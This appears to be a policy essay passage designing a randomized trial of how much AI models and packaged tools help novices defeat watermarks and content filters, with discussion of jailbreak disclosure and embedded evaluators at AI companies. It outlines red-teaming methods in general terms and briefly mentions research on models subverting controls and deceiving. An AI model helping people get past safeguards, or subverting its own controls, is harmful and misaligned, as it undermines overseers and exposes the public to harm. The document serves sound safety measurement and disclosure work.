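A trial could show how many novices can defeat a safeguard with AI and how many could have done so without it, which none of these proposals would show. It would recruit novices, technical users who can program but have never worked on AI security, and AI security experts. Researchers would give everyone search engines and forums, then randomly assign people at each skill level to receive nothing more, a general-purpose AI model, or an existing packaged tool. Comparing the groups would show what the model or the tool adds.

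A screening test on a similar safeguard would sort people by skill better than their degrees or self-descriptions would. Laboratories should also ask people about their experience with AI models, because someone who knows nothing about watermarks may still have spent months getting around refusals.

Each person would try to defeat two safeguards on computers the researchers control. One would be a watermark made with a key used nowhere else. The other would be a filter that stops a model from revealing harmless invented facts, such as the properties of a fictional chemical. Inventing the facts also keeps testers from finding the answers online without getting past any safeguard, a risk that Clymer and colleagues raise about using harmless substitutes for dangerous questions.

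The test safeguards should be as close as possible to the ones that companies use. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an AI agent that broke 75% of simplified textbook defences for image classifiers broke only 13% of defences from real research. The best agent broke 21% of the research defences. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are out of date.

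The AI that helps the non-experts should include an agent that can run programs, since testing only chatbots would repeat the RAND trial's main limitation. It should keep its normal safeguards, because the public uses AI with those safeguards in place. In the filter test, it must be a different model from the one under attack. Any refusals to help count as part of the result.

Some people in the search-only group will find a packaged tool by themselves. Researchers should record this and keep those people in the analysis, because it shows how far such tools have already spread among people who look for them.

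Comparing three kinds of help can't show whether a model adds anything for someone who already has the tool. That needs a fourth group with both the tool and a model. That group would also need to be large, because showing that two success rates are the same takes more people than showing that they differ. If 60% succeed with the tool alone and 60% with the tool and a model, estimating the difference to within five percentage points either way takes about 740 people per group, and estimating it to within ten points takes about 185.

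### What to record for each person

| Outcome | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Success | The safeguard's owner checks each result without knowing which group it came from |
| Time | Hours of work until the first confirmed success, counting people who gave up |
| Cost | Money spent on models, tools and replacement accounts |
| Attempts | Tries before the first success, and how many of them the owner's monitoring noticed |
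| Quality | How much of the text's meaning or the picture's appearance is left, or how close the answer comes to an unguarded model's |
| Survival | Whether the same method still works after the owner repairs the safeguard |

Only the owner of a watermark can run the real detector on every result, but the owner also has an interest in reporting that attempts to remove it failed. Researchers could therefore mix in unaltered watermarked passages and passages written by people. An owner who reported finding the watermark in everything would then flag the human writing too. Participants should say whether they think they removed the watermark before they see the detector's result. Comparing their answers with the results would show how many people would have trusted a removal method that didn't work.

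Participants should be able to use the detector while they work only if they could in real life. Anyone can check an image for SynthID, but only approved organisations can check Claude's text, so the trial may need one version with access to the detector and one without.

Average times can mislead if they cover only the people who succeed. Suppose five of 100 people succeed without AI, in two hours on average, and 30 of 100 succeed with it, in four hours on average. AI seems to double the time, but only because the slower people without AI never finished and so were not counted. Laboratories can avoid this problem by reporting the share of all participants who had succeeded by the end of each hour.

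Researchers should test in two ways whether successful methods survive a repair to the safeguard. They should first rerun each method unchanged, then give the same people another afternoon to adapt it. If a repair stops 95 of 100 methods but novices with an AI model get 60 of those working again by evening, the repair has delayed attackers very little. AI may make the biggest difference at this stage, because script kiddies have usually had to wait for someone else to fix a broken tool.

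For a watermark, the owner should also run an updated detector on the files that people altered before the repair, in case they still contain some trace of the mark.

### What to track after release

A trial can't show how many people will bother trying to get past a safeguard. AI developers would need to collect that from real use, starting with the time from a safeguard's release until they have confirmed that a packaged tool defeats it. The removers published within days of Anthropic's announcement may not meet that standard, because some of the first tools didn't affect the mark in Claude's text. AI developers should also try to find out whether the toolmaker used an AI model.

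The number of distinct users is harder to establish, but the developer of a hosted model can estimate the number of accounts with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a monitoring system finds 200 accounts using a jailbreak, a separate review finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The review caught 15% of the accounts on the first list (30 of 200). If it also caught 15% of all accounts using the jailbreak, there are about 1,000, of which the developer has seen 320. Both searches probably tend to catch the same careless people, which would make the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

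Watermark removers leave the developer no such records. The nearest substitutes would be download counts or the customer records of a website that sells watermark removal.

Developers should measure detection time from the first use of a method that they can find in their logs to the moment they noticed it, and repair time from then until the method stops working. Starting from the first outside report would make a developer look quick even if people had used the method for months before anyone reported it. Developers should also report each repair's success rate and how many harmless requests it newly blocks. Anthropic gave the success rate for Fable 5's new filter but not the number of harmless requests it newly blocks.

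### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Of 10,000 people who want to remove a watermark, 2% can do so using search engines alone, 10% with an AI model and 60% with a packaged tool. The share is also 60% among people who have both the tool and a model.

If nobody has the tool, 200 people succeed without the model and 1,000 with it. The model's uplift is fivefold, or 800 people. If everyone has the tool, 6,000 succeed either way and the uplift is zero. Between these extremes it depends on how far the tool has spread:

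| People who have the tool | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Added by the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 5 |
| 2,500 | 1,650 | 2,250 | 600 | 1.4 |
| 9,000 | 5,420 | 5,500 | 80 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 1 |

A developer could truthfully report any of these ratios. "Fivefold uplift" would make the most alarming headline, even though it describes the row with the fewest successes. For decisions about defence spending, how many people have the tool matters far more than whether they have a model. Giving the tool to 2,500 people who have no AI adds 1,450 successes, while giving all 10,000 people a model adds 800.

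The table should be read differently if the toolmaker couldn't have built the tool without AI. The fair comparison is then between 200 successes with neither the tool nor the model and 5,500 when 9,000 people have the tool and everyone has the model. AI would be responsible for 5,300 extra successes, but a trial conducted after the tool had spread would show only 80. Laboratories should therefore record a tool's origin.

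### Cost and the speed of change

Detecting the rise from 2% to 10% with 80% power takes about 137 people per group. Nine groups of that size would need 1,233 people, nearly eight times as many as in the RAND trial. For the comparison between the model and the tool, fewer than 15 people per group would be enough to detect a difference between 10% and 60%. A sensible compromise would be to spend most of the money on novices, whose three groups would need 411 people, and use small groups of technical users and experts to check that the tasks are possible.

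A trial this large takes months, and models improve in the meantime. The RAND trial finished in January 2026, and by the time its report came out on 28 May, anyone could use agents able to solve all its exercises. This delay is a serious objection to a single large trial, but a weaker one to small, regular trials that use the same tasks and a standing pool of volunteers. Tests with agents alone cost very little, as the follow-up to the RAND trial showed, so developers could run them for every new model and bring in human participants when the results change.

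Some of the measures need no trial. Developers can calculate detection and repair times from logs they already have, so cost is a poor reason not to publish those times.

### Ethics and legal risk

Participants would spend hours learning to defeat safeguards, and some might use the skill afterwards. Researchers can limit what participants take away by using harmless invented facts and a watermark key used only in the trial, and by keeping the tools on their own machines. The methods may still work elsewhere, but novices in the tool group would be using software that anyone can download, so the trial would teach them little that a curious person couldn't already learn. The expert groups call for more caution because someone in them may discover something new. Those participants should agree to report any discovery to the safeguard's owner before telling anyone else.

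Researchers who test real products also face legal risk. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks. A trial would therefore need the developer's written permission, which the developer could refuse.

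Developers have a legal reason not to measure how many novices get past their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a company's own record of its risks could later help someone sue it for negligence, and these measurements would be such a record. A legal duty to measure would remove some of this disincentive, because every company would then have to keep the same records.

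### The risk of publishing results

A trial report can give success rates, times and costs without describing any methods, but even these results carry some risk. For example, reporting that 60% of novices beat a named safeguard with a free tool would advertise the tool. Researchers can reduce the harm by telling the safeguard's owner in advance, waiting for a repair before publishing, and referring to tools by type rather than by name. Waiting helps less with watermarks, because a repair can't restore marks that people have already removed.

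Too much secrecy can also do harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a real route for reporting jailbreaks, and that both require non-disclosure agreements for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Someone who finds a method that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the other companies. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

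Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed delay. Anthropic already does something similar for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, though it doesn't pay for them. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that grades reports, alerts every affected company and publishes how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a stake in the growth of such work. The proposal is still good, because it separates the numbers the public needs from the methods attackers want. To show how far AI models help non-experts, it would also need to include how skilled a person must be to use each jailbreak.

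### Who should run the tests

Developers have the detectors and logs and can change a safeguard in the middle of a test, but they also benefit from good results. Outsiders don't have that conflict of interest, but they lack the access. Since autumn 2026, two companies have tried to address this by letting outside evaluators work inside them.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without a company veto. However, Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

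METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A report on novices and safeguards would lose little if the company redacted the methods, but it would be useless without the success rates or the baseline. Before the trial, evaluators should therefore get the company's written agreement not to remove those numbers.

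OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, covering work with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). The programme's rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and delays before publication. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

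Researchers running a trial of novices need internal chat less than they need the detector, the abuse logs and the dates of repairs. The bigger obstacle is that much of the announced work studies what models do by themselves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of checking OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project would measure how many people can get past a filter.

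The usual case for embedding evaluators in AI companies applies only partly here. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise during development. Novices can normally use only what a company has released, so testing the finished model is appropriate for this purpose. Evaluators still need to work inside the company to confirm successes and count users, but they could recruit participants and run the trial elsewhere.

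SecureBio has particularly relevant experience because it helped run the trial of novices on written biology questions. It also works with Anthropic as an evaluator. In a practical arrangement, an outside organization like SecureBio would design the trial and publish the plan in advance, the developer would check the results without knowing which trial group they came from, and embedded evaluators would audit the logs. A government body such as the AI Security Institute could take over where even the test material is dangerous.

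However, access won't make up for a badly designed test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatability matters especially here because a success rate for novices means little until someone has measured it the same way on the next model and the next version of the filter.
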